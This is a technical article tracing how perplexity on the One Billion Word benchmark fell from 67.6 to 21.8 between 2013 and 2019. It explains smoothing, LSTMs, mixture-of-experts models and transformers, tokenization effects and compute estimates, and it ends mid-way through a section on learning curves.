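# The decline of perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark

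## What does perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark measure?

The One Billion Word benchmark is a collection of English news sentences for comparing language models, the programs that predict the next word of a text. Researchers at Google and two outside colleagues released it in December 2013. A model trains on 99% of the sentences, then predicts a small sample of the rest word by word. Its score is its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it has left to choose from at each step, so lower is better. The baseline at release was an n-gram model that scored 67.6. A large LSTM reached 30.0 in 2016, and a transformer reached 21.8 in 2019.

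### The models

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Phone keyboards, speech recognisers and translation programs need these probabilities. *A Billion Words* (Orr and Chelba, 2014) describes a phone keyboard on which the input patterns for "Yankees" and "takes" look almost the same. If the previous two words were "New York", "Yankees" is a much better guess.

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting. A 5-gram model looks up how often the last four words occurred in sequence in the training text and how often each word followed them. It ignores earlier words. Even a little context lowers perplexity greatly. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports a perplexity of 962 on Wall Street Journal text for a model that uses no previous words, 170 with one previous word and 109 with two.

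A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each word to the next. In principle any earlier word can influence a prediction, but in a plain recurrent network the influence of early words fades quickly. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates, small learned functions that control what the state keeps and what it overwrites, so information lasts over more words. A transformer uses all the earlier words in its window at once for each prediction, instead of carrying a state from word to word. It combines them in a weighted mix, with weights that depend on the words themselves.

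### Perplexity and bits

Let N be the number of words in the test text, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came, each in view of the words before it. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

This is the same as multiplying all the probabilities together, taking the Nth root and inverting the result.

The benchmark's own notes, *README.perplexity and such*, illustrate the counting with the sentence "I like bench-marking". "Bench-marking" is not in the vocabulary, so an unknown-word symbol replaces it. The model must also predict the end of the sentence, but not the beginning, so the three words require four predictions. Suppose a hypothetical model gives probabilities of 1/32 to "I", 1/128 to "like", 1/512 to the unknown-word symbol and 1/8 to the end of the sentence. Their product is 1/16,777,216, and the fourth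 root of that is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64.

The calculation is easier in bits. A probability of 1/32 is 5 bits, because 32 is 2 to the fifth power, and the other three are 7, 9 and 3 bits. The total is 24 bits, or 6 per prediction. The average number of bits per word is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is 2 raised to that number, so the perplexity here is 2 to the sixth power, or 64.

A perplexity of 64 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words, though more than 64 words may have been possible. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", although three words are still possible at every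 step.

A perplexity of 67.6 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 6.08 bits per word, and 21.8 corresponds to 4.45. The same change is therefore a 68% fall in perplexity but a 27% fall in cross-entropy. Perplexity makes progress look larger because it halves with each bit saved per word. *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) points out that cross-entropy is the number of bits per word that the text would take up if compressed with the model. The benchmark's compressed test set would thus shrink from about 121 kilobytes to about 89.

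A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the benchmark's whole vocabulary would need 19.6 bits per word. The 2013 n-gram baseline needed over 13 bits fewer, and later neural networks had cut another 1.6 bits by 2019. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the language itself, which is above zero because news sentences are not fully predictable.

A lower perplexity usually goes with better speech recognition or translation, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that it does not guarantee either.

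### Building the corpus

Before 2013, researchers tested language models on texts they chose and prepared in their own ways. Orr and Chelba complain that this made results very hard to reproduce. The benchmark was meant to standardize both the text and its preparation. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) explains its size as a compromise. The corpus had to be large because methods that look good on a little text may lose their advantage on more. But scaling up a new method takes a lot of work, and a corpus that only a few groups could handle would have excluded most researchers. For computationally demanding methods, the paper suggests training on the first partition of the data or the first ten, about 10 million or 100 million words.

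The benchmark's text came from the News Crawl collection of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). The team took all the English material, standardised the punctuation and split the text into words, treating punctuation marks as separate words. Removing duplicate sentences then cut the corpus from about 2.9 billion words to 829,250,940 (counting sentence-boundary markers), so the One Billion Word benchmark is smaller than its name suggests.

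The vocabulary contains every word that occurs at least three times and has 793,471 entries, including the sentence markers. The unknown-word symbol replaces all other words. Because the vocabulary is so large, this affects only 0.28% of the words in the test set, or about 450 words.

Next the team shuffled the sentences and divided them into 100 parts, using 99 for training. They shuffled the remaining part again and split it into 50 pieces, one of which is the test set. It has 159,658 words, counting the end of each sentence as a word but not the beginning, as in the example above.

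Because the sentences are shuffled, the one before a given test sentence has nothing to do with it, and a model gains nothing from remembering what an article was about. Chelba and colleagues wrote that the benchmark "is not useful" for testing models that capture context across sentence boundaries. They had little choice about the order, because the source text had already come to them in random order. The benchmark therefore measures prediction within single sentences, which are short. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) reports that 95% of the training sentences are under 256 bytes, which is a few dozen words at most.

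### Why 67.6 was a strong baseline

An n-gram model based on raw counts assigns zero probability to any n-word sequence that does not appear in the training text. A single zero makes the perplexity of the whole test set infinite. The usual fix is smoothing, which moves some probability from sequences that occurred in training to those that did not. Smoothing methods differ in how much probability they move and how they distribute it.

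Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Kneser and Ney published in 1995, subtracts a fixed discount from every count above zero. Suppose the discount is 0.75, and a run of four words occurred ten times in training, followed by four different words. A word that followed it four times keeps a probability of (4 − 0.75)/10, or 0.325. The four discounts free 3 counts out of 10, so 30% of the probability goes to a second prediction based on only the last three words. The method makes that prediction in a similar way, passing some of the probability on to a prediction from two words, and continues down to single words.

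Kneser-Ney differs from older methods in how it makes the shorter predictions. Chen and Goodman explain this with the word "Francisco", which is common in many corpora but comes only after "San". A method based on plain frequency would treat "Francisco" as likely after many word sequences it has never followed. Kneser-Ney instead counts how many different words come before it. Only one does, so "Francisco" gets a low probability everywhere except after "San", where the two-word count already makes it likely.

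Chen and Goodman compared the main smoothing methods on four corpora, with training sets of many sizes. The winner throughout was a modified Kneser-Ney of their own, with separate discounts for runs that occur once, twice, and three or more times. By about 2000 it had become the standard baseline for n-gram models. This is the method behind the 67.6. Chelba and colleagues used it with five-word runs and kept all 1.1 billion n-grams that they found. Their other n-gram results show how much the smoothing matters:

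| Model (all 5-gram) | n-grams kept | Training | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney | 1.1 billion | 3 hours, 100 CPUs | 67.6 | 6.08 |
| Katz | 1.1 billion | 2 hours, 100 CPUs | 79.9 | 6.32 |
| Stupid Backoff | not given | 0.4 hours, 200 CPUs | 87.9 | 6.46 |
| Katz, pruned | 15 million | 2 hours, 100 CPUs | 127.5 | 6.99 |
| Kneser-Ney, pruned | 15 million | 3 hours, 100 CPUs | 243.2 | 7.93 |

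Katz smoothing discounts only the small counts, and for unseen runs it falls back on ordinary frequencies, so it makes the "Francisco" mistake. Stupid Backoff, which is attractive for its speed, does not discount counts. If a run is missing, it uses the frequency from a shorter run multiplied by a constant. The results do not add up to one, so Chelba and colleagues had to rescale them over the whole vocabulary before computing perplexity.

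Counting longer runs of words would not have helped much. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, 2014) extended the Kneser-Ney model on the same corpus from five words to eight. Perplexity fell from 67.6 at five words to 64.3 at six, 63.2 at seven and 62.9 at eight. With Katz smoothing, perplexity rose with every added word and reached 83.5 at eight. Plain counting was close to its limit on this corpus, and getting well below 60 took a different method. Recurrent networks in the same 2013 paper had already scored as low as 51.3.

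The last two rows of the table concern pruning, which means deleting most of the n-grams to save memory. When only 15 million of the 1.1 billion n-grams remain, the order reverses and Kneser-Ney is far behind Katz. *Study on Interaction between Entropy Pruning and Kneser-Ney Smoothing* (Chelba, Brants and colleagues, 2010) had described this effect three years earlier and reported that it also harmed speech recognition in Google's voice search. *Pruning of KN-smoothed models* (Stolcke, 2010), a short message to a mailing list, explains the cause. The pruning method chooses which n-grams to delete based partly on how often each run of words occurs, which it estimates from the model's probabilities for shorter n-grams. Kneser-Ney deliberately sets those probabilities so that they don't reflect frequency, and as a result a run containing "Francisco" looks rare when it is not.

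Chelba and colleagues note in the 2013 paper that n-gram models in practical use were normally pruned, often heavily. Most products of the time therefore could not have reached the perplexity of 67.6.

### Words and tokens

All the scores so far are word-level, meaning they average over the benchmark's own words. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), which reported the score of 30.0, used the corpus without preprocessing and with the same vocabulary of 793,471 words, so its result can be compared directly with the 67.6.

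Most language models today predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. For example, "benchmarking" might become "bench", "mark" and "ing". The later pieces are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. Averaging over more units, many of them easy to guess, lowers perplexity even if the model is no better at predicting the text.

Fortunately one can convert between the two. As *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* observes, the total information in a test set is the same however one cuts it up. The number of words times the bits per word must equal the number of tokens times the bits per token. It follows that

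word-level perplexity = (token-level perplexity)^(tokens per word)

A perplexity of 20 per token, at 1.2 tokens per word, is about 36 per word. The number of tokens per word is the exponent in this conversion, so the result is very sensitive to how the text is split. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) works through a real case, the Llama 2 model on a collection of old books, where 3,007,061 words became 5,106,780 tokens. At that rate of 1.7 tokens per word, 20 per token would be about 162 per word. In the other direction, the 2019 record of 21.8 per word would be 13 per token at 1.2 tokens per word, and the 2013 n-gram baseline would be 33. Comparing that 33 directly with the word-level figures would make the n-gram model look about level with the 2016 LSTM.

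The word count for this benchmark must be the official 159,658, which includes punctuation marks and sentence ends. Counting only the words between spaces in ordinary text gives a different exponent. The vocabulary must also match, because a model with a smaller vocabulary would treat more of the test set as unknown words, and predicting that some rare word comes next is much easier than predicting which one.

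*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes how badly token-level perplexity can mislead. If a text is in a script absent from a model's training data, the tokenizer breaks it into single bytes. This greatly increases the number of tokens, which lowers the perplexity even though the model has learned nothing of the language.

Many researchers now avoid the problem by dividing the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure is not fully neutral either. They tested untrained models that give every token the same probability, and on English web text a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scored best. The differences in score came only from the tokenizer. Word-level perplexity has the same flaw, since on a fixed test set it divides the same total by the number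 of words. It remains a fair measure of how well a model and its tokenizer together predict the text, but not of how much the model has learned.

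## How did perplexity fall from 67.6 to 21.8?

Between 2013 and 2019, the cross-entropy of the best single model fell by 1.63 bits per word. The 2013 paper that set the baseline also achieved the first 0.40 bits of this reduction, by combining recurrent networks with n-gram features. A 2016 paper on LSTMs cut another 0.77 bits, nearly half of the total. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many parts for each word, cut 0.10 bits in 2017, and transformers cut the last 0.36 in 2018 and 2019.

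### Recurrent networks with n-gram features, 2013 to 2015

Chelba and colleagues reported a perplexity of 51.3 from two models running in parallel. One was a recurrent network with a state of 1,024 numbers. The other was a maximum-entropy model, which learns a weight for each of many patterns, such as "York" followed by "Yankees", and scores a candidate word by adding the weights of the patterns that fit. The patterns covered the nine preceding words in order and the last 15 words in any order.

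The recurrent network and the n-gram patterns together had 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of these must have belonged to the patterns, because the total stayed at 20 billion when the team shrank the network. Enlarging the network still lowered perplexity, from 58.3 with a state of 256 numbers to 54.5 with 512 and 51.3 with 1,024. Recurrent networks still needed n-grams to perform well at this time. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* lists one from 2015 that had no n-gram features and scored 68.3, slightly worse than the Kneser-Ney baseline.

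Chelba and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several models and reached a perplexity of 43.8. Such an ensemble does well when its models fail on different words. Suppose one model gives two words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.1. Each model alone has a perplexity of 100 on the pair. Averaging their predictions gives both words a probability of 0.0505, for a perplexity of about 20. The best mixture put 61% of the weight on the largest recurrent network and 13% on the middle one. The team was surprised that Stupid Backoff got 20% and the much better Kneser-Ney model only 6%.

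No one beat the single-model record over the next two years. Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba came close in 2014, scoring 52.9 with a sparse non-negative matrix model that used no neural network. The model had 33 billion parameters and predicted words from skip-grams, which are word sequences with gaps. Ensembles improved a little. In 2015, two groups combined a recurrent network with Kneser-Ney and scored 42.4 and 42.0, and a larger mixture that included the skip-gram model reached 41.0.

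### The LSTMs of 2016

In February 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and four colleagues at Google lowered the single-model record to 30.0 and the ensemble record to 23.7. They used LSTMs without n-gram features and worked mostly on making very large LSTMs trainable.

The main obstacle was the output layer. A neural language model ends in a softmax, which turns a score for every word in the vocabulary into a probability. If h is the list of numbers that summarises the context and e_w is a list of the same length for word w, then

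z_w = h · e_w and p(w) = exp(z_w) / (sum of exp(z) over all words)

The sum runs over all 793,471 words in the vocabulary. If each word is represented by a list of 1,024 numbers, the sum takes about 812 million multiplications per prediction, over five times as many as the two LSTM layers in the team's best models.

Jozefowicz and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid most of this computation in training. Each training step covered 2,560 predictions, 20 from each of 128 streams of text. For each step, the program drew 8,192 random "noise" words and used the same ones for all 2,560 predictions. The model had to pick out the true next word from 8,193 candidates instead of 793,471, which is about 100 times less work. Common words come up as noise more often than rare ones, so the method corrects each score by subtracting the logarithm of the word's probability of being drawn. In testing,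 the model computes the full sum, so the reported perplexities are exact.

Noise-contrastive estimation, an older sampling method, trains the model to classify each candidate separately as a real word or noise. In a direct comparison on a mid-sized LSTM, it reached a perplexity of 97 after one pass through the data, while importance sampling reached 60. After 50 passes, the perplexities were 46.1 for noise-contrastive estimation and 43.7 for importance sampling.

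Projection layers reduced the number of output parameters needed for a large LSTM state. A larger state can hold more information, but the output layer grows in proportion to the size of its input. Feeding it a state of 8,192 numbers directly would take 6.5 billion output parameters. A projection layer first compresses the state to 1,024 numbers, which reduces that number to 0.81 billion. The LSTM also receives the compressed state when it processes the next word.

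Once the team had made the output layer manageable, it could test the effect of size. Single-layer LSTMs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, each projected to 512 numbers, reached perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. Their total parameter counts hardly differed (0.82 to 0.83 billion) because almost all the parameters represented input and output words, but the LSTM layer grew from about 2.4 million parameters to 9.4 million. Perplexity thus fell by about a fifth with little change in the total. The smallest of these LSTMs was still worse than the 2013 record. Replacing the LSTM with a plain recurrent network of comparable size raised perplexity by only about 5 points, so size contributed more than the LSTM's gates did.

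Large models were prone to overfitting, which means learning the training sentences too closely to do well on new ones. The team was surprised that even fairly small LSTMs overfit on a corpus this big. They reduced the problem with dropout, which sets a random share of the values passed between layers to zero during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. An LSTM with 8,192 units had a perplexity of 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with half of the values dropped. Some overfitting remained, with perplexity up to 6 points lower on the training text than on the test set. The gap was smaller in a trial with only the 100,000 most frequent words, which suggested to the team that the models used too many parameters for rare words.

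Two layers of 8,192 units, each projected to 1,024 numbers, reached a perplexity of 30.6 with 1.8 billion parameters. The last step, to 30.0, changed the input layer to compute each word's list of numbers from its spelling, instead of storing a separate list for every word. The model did this with a character-level convolutional network (CNN), whose small filters slide along the letters. This cut the input layer from 820 million parameters to 72 million. It also lets a model handle words that were not in the training data. For example, the misspelling "incerdible" got a list of numbers closest to that of "incredible".

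The same method worked badly on the output side. A model that also computed its output lists from spelling had only 0.29 billion parameters, but its perplexity was 39.8 because it could not distinguish words that look alike but mean different things. Adding a small learned correction for each word lowered the perplexity to 35.8. A version that spelled out the next word letter by letter had a perplexity of 47.9.

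The ensemble, a weighted average of the ten best LSTMs, had a perplexity of 26.1. Adding the old Kneser-Ney model lowered this to 25.1, and adding the skip-gram model instead lowered it to 23.7. Counting methods therefore still captured information that ten large LSTMs missed, though much less than in 2013, when recurrent networks depended on them. The best LSTM beat Kneser-Ney on words of every frequency, and by the widest margin on rare ones.

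### Gated convolutions and mixtures of experts

An LSTM must process words one at a time, which slows training on hardware built for parallel computation. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) removed this constraint. Each layer of its network combines the last few words in a fixed window, then multiplies every resulting number by a gate between 0 and 1 computed from the same window. Stacking layers lets the network use more words. With windows of five words, two layers cover nine words and three cover 13. The context is still limited, but this matters little for sentences that average 20 words.

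The 2017 conference version of the paper reports a perplexity of 31.9. This was not a record, but the network had 428 million parameters, compared with 1.04 billion for the best LSTM. Part of the reduction came from an adaptive softmax, which uses shorter lists of numbers to represent rare words than frequent ones.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, added parameters without using them all at once. They placed a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. This layer consists of many small networks, the experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word and combines their outputs. The best version had 256 experts, four of them active at a time, and 6.0 billion parameters in total. Its perplexity was 28.0.

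To isolate the effect of the extra parameters, the team trained models with different numbers of experts but about the same amount of arithmetic per word. Perplexity was 45.0 with 4 experts, 39.7 with 32, 35.7 with 256 and 34.1 with 4,096. Adding experts helped less once the layer passed about a billion parameters. On a corpus of 100 billion words, the gains continued well past that size, which suggests that the benchmark's training text was too small for models of this kind.

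Without a penalty for uneven use, the gating network tended to choose the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often. In one test without the penalty, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. Adding the penalty lowered perplexity to about 35.6.

### Transformers with adaptive inputs

Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, applied the transformer to the benchmark and extended the adaptive softmax to the input layer. Their model represents each of the 60,000 most frequent words with 1,024 numbers, each of the next 100,000 with 256, and each of the remaining 640,000 with 64. This takes about 128 million parameters, whereas using 1,024 numbers for every word would take over 800 million. Additional layers expand the shorter representations to 1,024 numbers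 before the transformer uses them.

The output layer uses the same bands. It first assigns probabilities to the frequent words and to two extra entries, one for each rarer band. A rare word's probability is then its band's probability times the word's probability within that band. The input and output layers can also share their word lists, which removes more parameters.

The first version of the paper, from September 2018, reported 24.14. The version of February 2019 gives results for three sizes:

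- 25.22 with 331 million parameters and 16 layers
- 23.91 with 465 million parameters and 20 layers
- 23.02 with 1.03 billion parameters and 24 wider layers

Even the smallest beat the 6-billion-parameter mixture of experts by almost 3 points, and the largest beat the 2016 ensemble.

Most of this gain came from changes other than the adaptive inputs. Baevski and Auli also tested the same transformer with character-based inputs, like those of the 2016 LSTM, and it scored 25.88, 4 points better than that LSTM. Adaptive inputs improved the score by another 0.7. The rest of the gain must come from the transformer, the output layer and the training method, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

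A further experiment, with smaller training batches, held the transformer fixed and varied only the word layers. All scores are word-level:

| Input | Output | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | Word pieces, shared with input | 235 million | 27.51 |
| Word pieces | Word pieces | 268 million | 27.13 |
| Words, fixed-size lists | Adaptive | 533 million | 27.06 |
| Words, adaptive | Adaptive | 458 million | 26.49 |
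| Characters | Adaptive | 366 million | 26.25 |
| Words, adaptive | Adaptive, shared with input | 331 million | 25.58 |

Sharing the word lists helped more than making the inputs adaptive. The models that predicted word pieces did poorly on rare words, whose probability is a product of several predictions. Character inputs did best on the rarest words but worse on the others.

In November 2018 a Google team tested how much increasing model size alone would lower perplexity. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for splitting one model across hundreds of processors, which the team used to train seven transformers on the benchmark. Perplexity fell from 35.0 with 0.14 billion parameters to 28.9 with 0.37 billion and 25.1 with 1.28 billion, then levelled off at 24.1 with 2.48 billion and 24.0 with 4.9 billion.

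The largest model was probably overfitting. Multiplying all its scores by 0.9 before the softmax, which makes every prediction a little less confident, lowered its perplexity to 23.5. A model that generalised well would not gain from this. On a larger Wikipedia corpus, the same doubling in size still brought a clear improvement. Baevski and Auli reached a similar score with fewer than a tenth of the parameters, so much besides size mattered. But their models trained for far longer, making well over 100 passes through the data, judging by the batch size and number of updates, compared with ten.

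### Why a long-context model helped on shuffled sentences

In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) set the record of 21.8 with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. A smaller version with 0.46 billion parameters scored 23.5. These results seem odd at first, because they designed the model to use long stretches of text and the benchmark has none.

Transformers usually train on text cut into fixed-length segments, and an ordinary transformer processes each segment without context from earlier ones. Transformer-XL keeps the internal results it computed for the previous segment and uses them as extra context for the next one. This required a new way to mark word order. The usual method numbers the positions within each segment, so the fifth words of both segments would get the same number. Transformer-XL instead uses the distance between two words, which is still meaningful when they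 are in different segments.

On shuffled sentences this memory can still repair the cuts. Suppose that one segment ends with "The mayor of New" and the next begins with "York said". An ordinary transformer must predict "York" with no context and "said" from "York" alone. Dai and colleagues call this context fragmentation. They chose the One Billion Word benchmark to measure it because a long memory has no other use there. They trained a model of about 0.3 billion parameters in three variants:

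| Variant | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Full Transformer-XL | 25.2 | 4.66 |
| With an older method of marking distance | 25.7 | 4.68 |
| Without memory of the previous segment | 27.1 | 4.76 |

The memory was worth 1.9 points and the new distance marks half a point.

Training on whole sentences is a simpler way to avoid fragmentation. Baevski and Auli did this, and their 331-million-parameter model scored 25.22, the same as the full Transformer-XL of about that size. The memory therefore seems to have fixed a problem caused by segmented training, rather than given the model an advantage over every ordinary transformer. A larger Transformer-XL did score better than Baevski and Auli's somewhat bigger model, 21.8 against 23.02, but the ablation covers only the small size and does not explain that lead.

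In July 2021, *H-Transformer-1D* still named Transformer-XL as the previous record holder. Many of the lower figures reported since 2020 are per token, so they are not directly comparable.

### The record and its differences in protocol

The dates below are those of the paper versions that contain the results.

| Kind | Date | Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
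| Single | December 2013 | Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 | 67.6 | 6.08 |
| Single | December 2013 | Recurrent network with maximum-entropy features | 20 | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| Single | 2014 | Sparse non-negative matrix | 33 | 52.9 | 5.73 |
| Single | February 2016 | Two-layer LSTM | 1.8 | 30.6 | 4.94 |
| Single | February 2016 | Two-layer LSTM, character inputs | 1.04 | 30.0 | 4.91 |
| Single | January 2017 | Mixture of experts | 6.0 | 28.0 | 4.81 |
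| Single | 2017 | Gated convolutions | 0.43 | 31.9 | 5.00 |
| Single | September 2018 | Transformer, adaptive inputs | 0.46 | 24.14 | 4.59 |
| Single | November 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow transformer (development set) | 4.9 | 24.0 | 4.58 |
| Single | January 2019 | Transformer-XL, base | 0.46 | 23.5 | 4.55 |
| Single | January 2019 | Transformer-XL, large | 0.8 | 21.8 | 4.45 |
| Single | February 2019 | Transformer, adaptive inputs | 0.33 | 25.22 | 4.66 |
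| Single | February 2019 | Transformer, adaptive inputs, large | 0.47 | 23.91 | 4.58 |
| Single | February 2019 | Transformer, adaptive inputs, very large | 1.03 | 23.02 | 4.52 |
| Ensemble | December 2013 | Recurrent networks and n-gram models | not given | 43.8 | 5.45 |
| Ensemble | 2015 | Large mixture with skip-gram model | not given | 41.0 | 5.36 |
| Ensemble | February 2016 | Ten LSTMs | not given | 26.1 | 4.71 |
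| Ensemble | February 2016 | Ten LSTMs and skip-gram model | over 100 | 23.7 | 4.57 |

The Mesh-TensorFlow result is the hardest to compare with the others because it comes from the development set, the held-out text that researchers use to choose settings. Baevski and Auli scored six models on both the development and test sets, and the test perplexity was higher each time, by 0.07 to 0.12. With a similar difference, Mesh-TensorFlow's 24.0 would be about 24.1 on the test set, roughly equal to the 24.14 from two months earlier. It is therefore doubtful that 24.0 was the best published result at the time, unless one accepts the 23.5 from rescaled scores.

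The papers also treat sentence boundaries differently. Jozefowicz and colleagues fed their LSTMs a continuous stream and never reset the state, so each sentence began with the state left over from an unrelated one. The Mesh-TensorFlow models trained on 256-token sequences that joined several sentences, and Transformer-XL carried its memory across boundaries. Dauphin and colleagues and Baevski and Auli presented each sentence alone. These differences should have little effect on the scores, since the sentences are shuffled.

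Parameter counts require more caution because papers report different figures for the same model. Baevski and Auli list the mixture of experts at 4.37 billion, excluding its input and output layers. Dai and colleagues give about 5 billion, *Mesh-TensorFlow* gives 6.5 billion, and the original paper gives a total of 6.0 billion.

One reported score does not fit with the others. Dauphin and colleagues list an LSTM by Kuchaiev and Ginsburg at 23.3 in 2017, which would have beaten every other single model by a wide margin. Dai and colleagues list a different variant from the same paper at 36.0. Baevski and Auli, like the Mesh-TensorFlow team, took 28.0 as the best earlier result for a single model, so the 23.3 was probably a mistake or on another scale.

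## How much of the fall came from better algorithms?

The published results do not allow an exact split between better algorithms and more computation. Every record model trained on the same text, but model size, training time and hardware all changed between 2013 and 2019. The cleanest comparison dates from 2017, when a mixture-of-experts model matched the perplexity of an LSTM while using about a twelfth of the arithmetic. Size also had a large effect. Among the LSTMs of 2016, the difference in cross-entropy between the smallest and one of the largest was half the record's total fall. The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is based on other texts.

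### Training time and arithmetic

The benchmark supplies the training set, so researchers could not lower perplexity by collecting more text. They could still build bigger models, train for more passes over the text and buy faster processors. A lower perplexity may therefore reflect a better method, more computation or both.

GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors times the hours each one ran) are a poor measure of that budget. The LSTM that scored 30.0 trained on 32 Nvidia K40 GPUs. According to *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, it took about five days to reach a perplexity of 35, ten days to reach 32.5 and three weeks to reach its best result. That is about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of them lowered perplexity by only 2.5 points. Baevski and Auli trained the transformer that scored 25.22 for 55 hours on 64 V100 GPUs, or about 3,500 GPU-hours. Measured in GPU-hours,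 the transformer seems to have done better with about a fifth of the computation.

But the V100 is a much faster processor. Nvidia rates it at up to 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which Baevski and Auli used, while the K40's peak is 4.29 trillion. Multiplying these speeds by the training time gives an upper bound on the arithmetic in each run:

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
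| Perplexity | 30.0 | 25.22 |
| GPU-hours | 16,100 | 3,500 |
| Peak speed per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 4.29 | 125 |
| Most arithmetic possible | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Estimated arithmetic | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The transformer's upper bound is over six times higher than the LSTM's. Neither run came near its bound, so the last row gives rougher but more realistic figures. The LSTM's figure uses a measured speed of 1.09 trillion operations per second on each K40, which Shazeer and colleagues list for the close relative that scored 30.6. The transformer's figure comes from counting operations directly. Training made 975,000 updates on up to 131,000 words each, or about 128 billion words with repetition. Each word involves about 260 million of the model's parameters, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each word. The product is 2 × 10²⁰ operations,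 about three times the LSTM's total.

These totals cover whole training runs, so they don't show how much arithmetic each model needed to reach the same score. The transformer may well have used less arithmetic than the LSTM by the time it passed 30.0 on its way to 25.22. The totals also leave out the trial runs each team made to choose its settings.

### What larger budgets achieved

The LSTMs of 2016 give some idea of how much size can lower perplexity without a new architecture. The smallest performed 2.4 million multiplications per word outside the output layer and reached a perplexity of 54.1. Another performed 151 million, 63 times as many, and reached 30.6. The difference is 0.82 bits per word, half of the 1.63 bits by which the record fell between 2013 and 2019. The larger model also had a second layer, a wider projection and more dropout, so size was not the only difference. Both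 models used the LSTM architecture, which dates from 1997.

Better algorithms helped make LSTMs of this size practical to train. One measure of their benefit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without them. The 2016 sampling experiment allows a rough estimate because it used the same LSTM throughout. With importance sampling, the model reached a perplexity of 45 after ten passes through the data, which took eight hours. With noise-contrastive estimation, it was still at 46.1 after 50 passes and 34 hours, so the gain was more than fourfold.

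Transformers also improved with more compute alone. Baevski and Auli's smallest model with adaptive inputs trained for 55 hours and reached a perplexity of 25.22, while their largest trained for 145 hours on the same 64 GPUs and reached 23.02. Their version with character-based inputs took 79 hours and scored 25.88, so adaptive inputs gave a better result in less time.

### The mixture-of-experts comparison

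The closest thing to a controlled test of a new architecture on this corpus is in the mixture-of-experts paper of 2017. Shazeer and colleagues compared their models with the 30.6 LSTM at an earlier stage of its training, when both had made ten passes through the data:

| Model | Multiplications per word (millions) | Training on K40 GPUs | Perplexity after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 151 | 59 hours, 32 GPUs | 34.7 |
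| Mixture of experts, low budget | 8.9 | 15 hours, 16 GPUs | 34.1 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 33.8 | 17 hours, 32 GPUs | 31.3 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 142.7 | 47 hours, 32 GPUs | 28.0 |

The low-budget mixture-of-experts model did slightly better than the LSTM with 6% of the multiplications, not counting the output layer, which both models need. Estimates based on training times and measured speeds include that layer. They come to about 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for the mixture of experts and 7.4 × 10¹⁸ for the LSTM, so the mixture of experts used 9% of the arithmetic, a compute-equivalent gain of about 12.

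The high-budget model used about as much arithmetic as the LSTM and was 0.31 bits per word better. After 100 passes through the training data, which took almost nine times as much arithmetic, the LSTM's perplexity was still 30.6. Yet the single-model record improved by only 0.10 bits per word in 2017, from a perplexity of 30.0 to 28.0, because the earlier record holder had trained for much longer. Changes in the record can therefore understate the value of a new method as well as overstate it.

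The better training procedure probably explains little of the gain. When the team used its own procedure to retrain one of the smaller 2016 LSTMs, it got 44.7 after ten passes, against 45.0 originally. The difference in memory is a more serious qualification. The comparison holds arithmetic roughly equal, but outside the word layers, the mixtures of experts in the table had 4.3 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the LSTM's 151 million.

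Baevski and Auli's paper compares the transformer's scores only with the published results of older models, so it is uncertain how much compute the transformer saved on this benchmark.

### Learning curves on the benchmark's text

Another approach is to estimate how much additional training text would produce the same improvement. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on random samples of the One Billion Word benchmark, ranging from 0.1% to 40% of the corpus. They searched for the best model size for each sample. To save computation, they limited the vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words, so their scores are not comparable with the record.

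Cross-entropy fell along a power law:

cross-entropy ∝ (amount of text)^(−0.0656)

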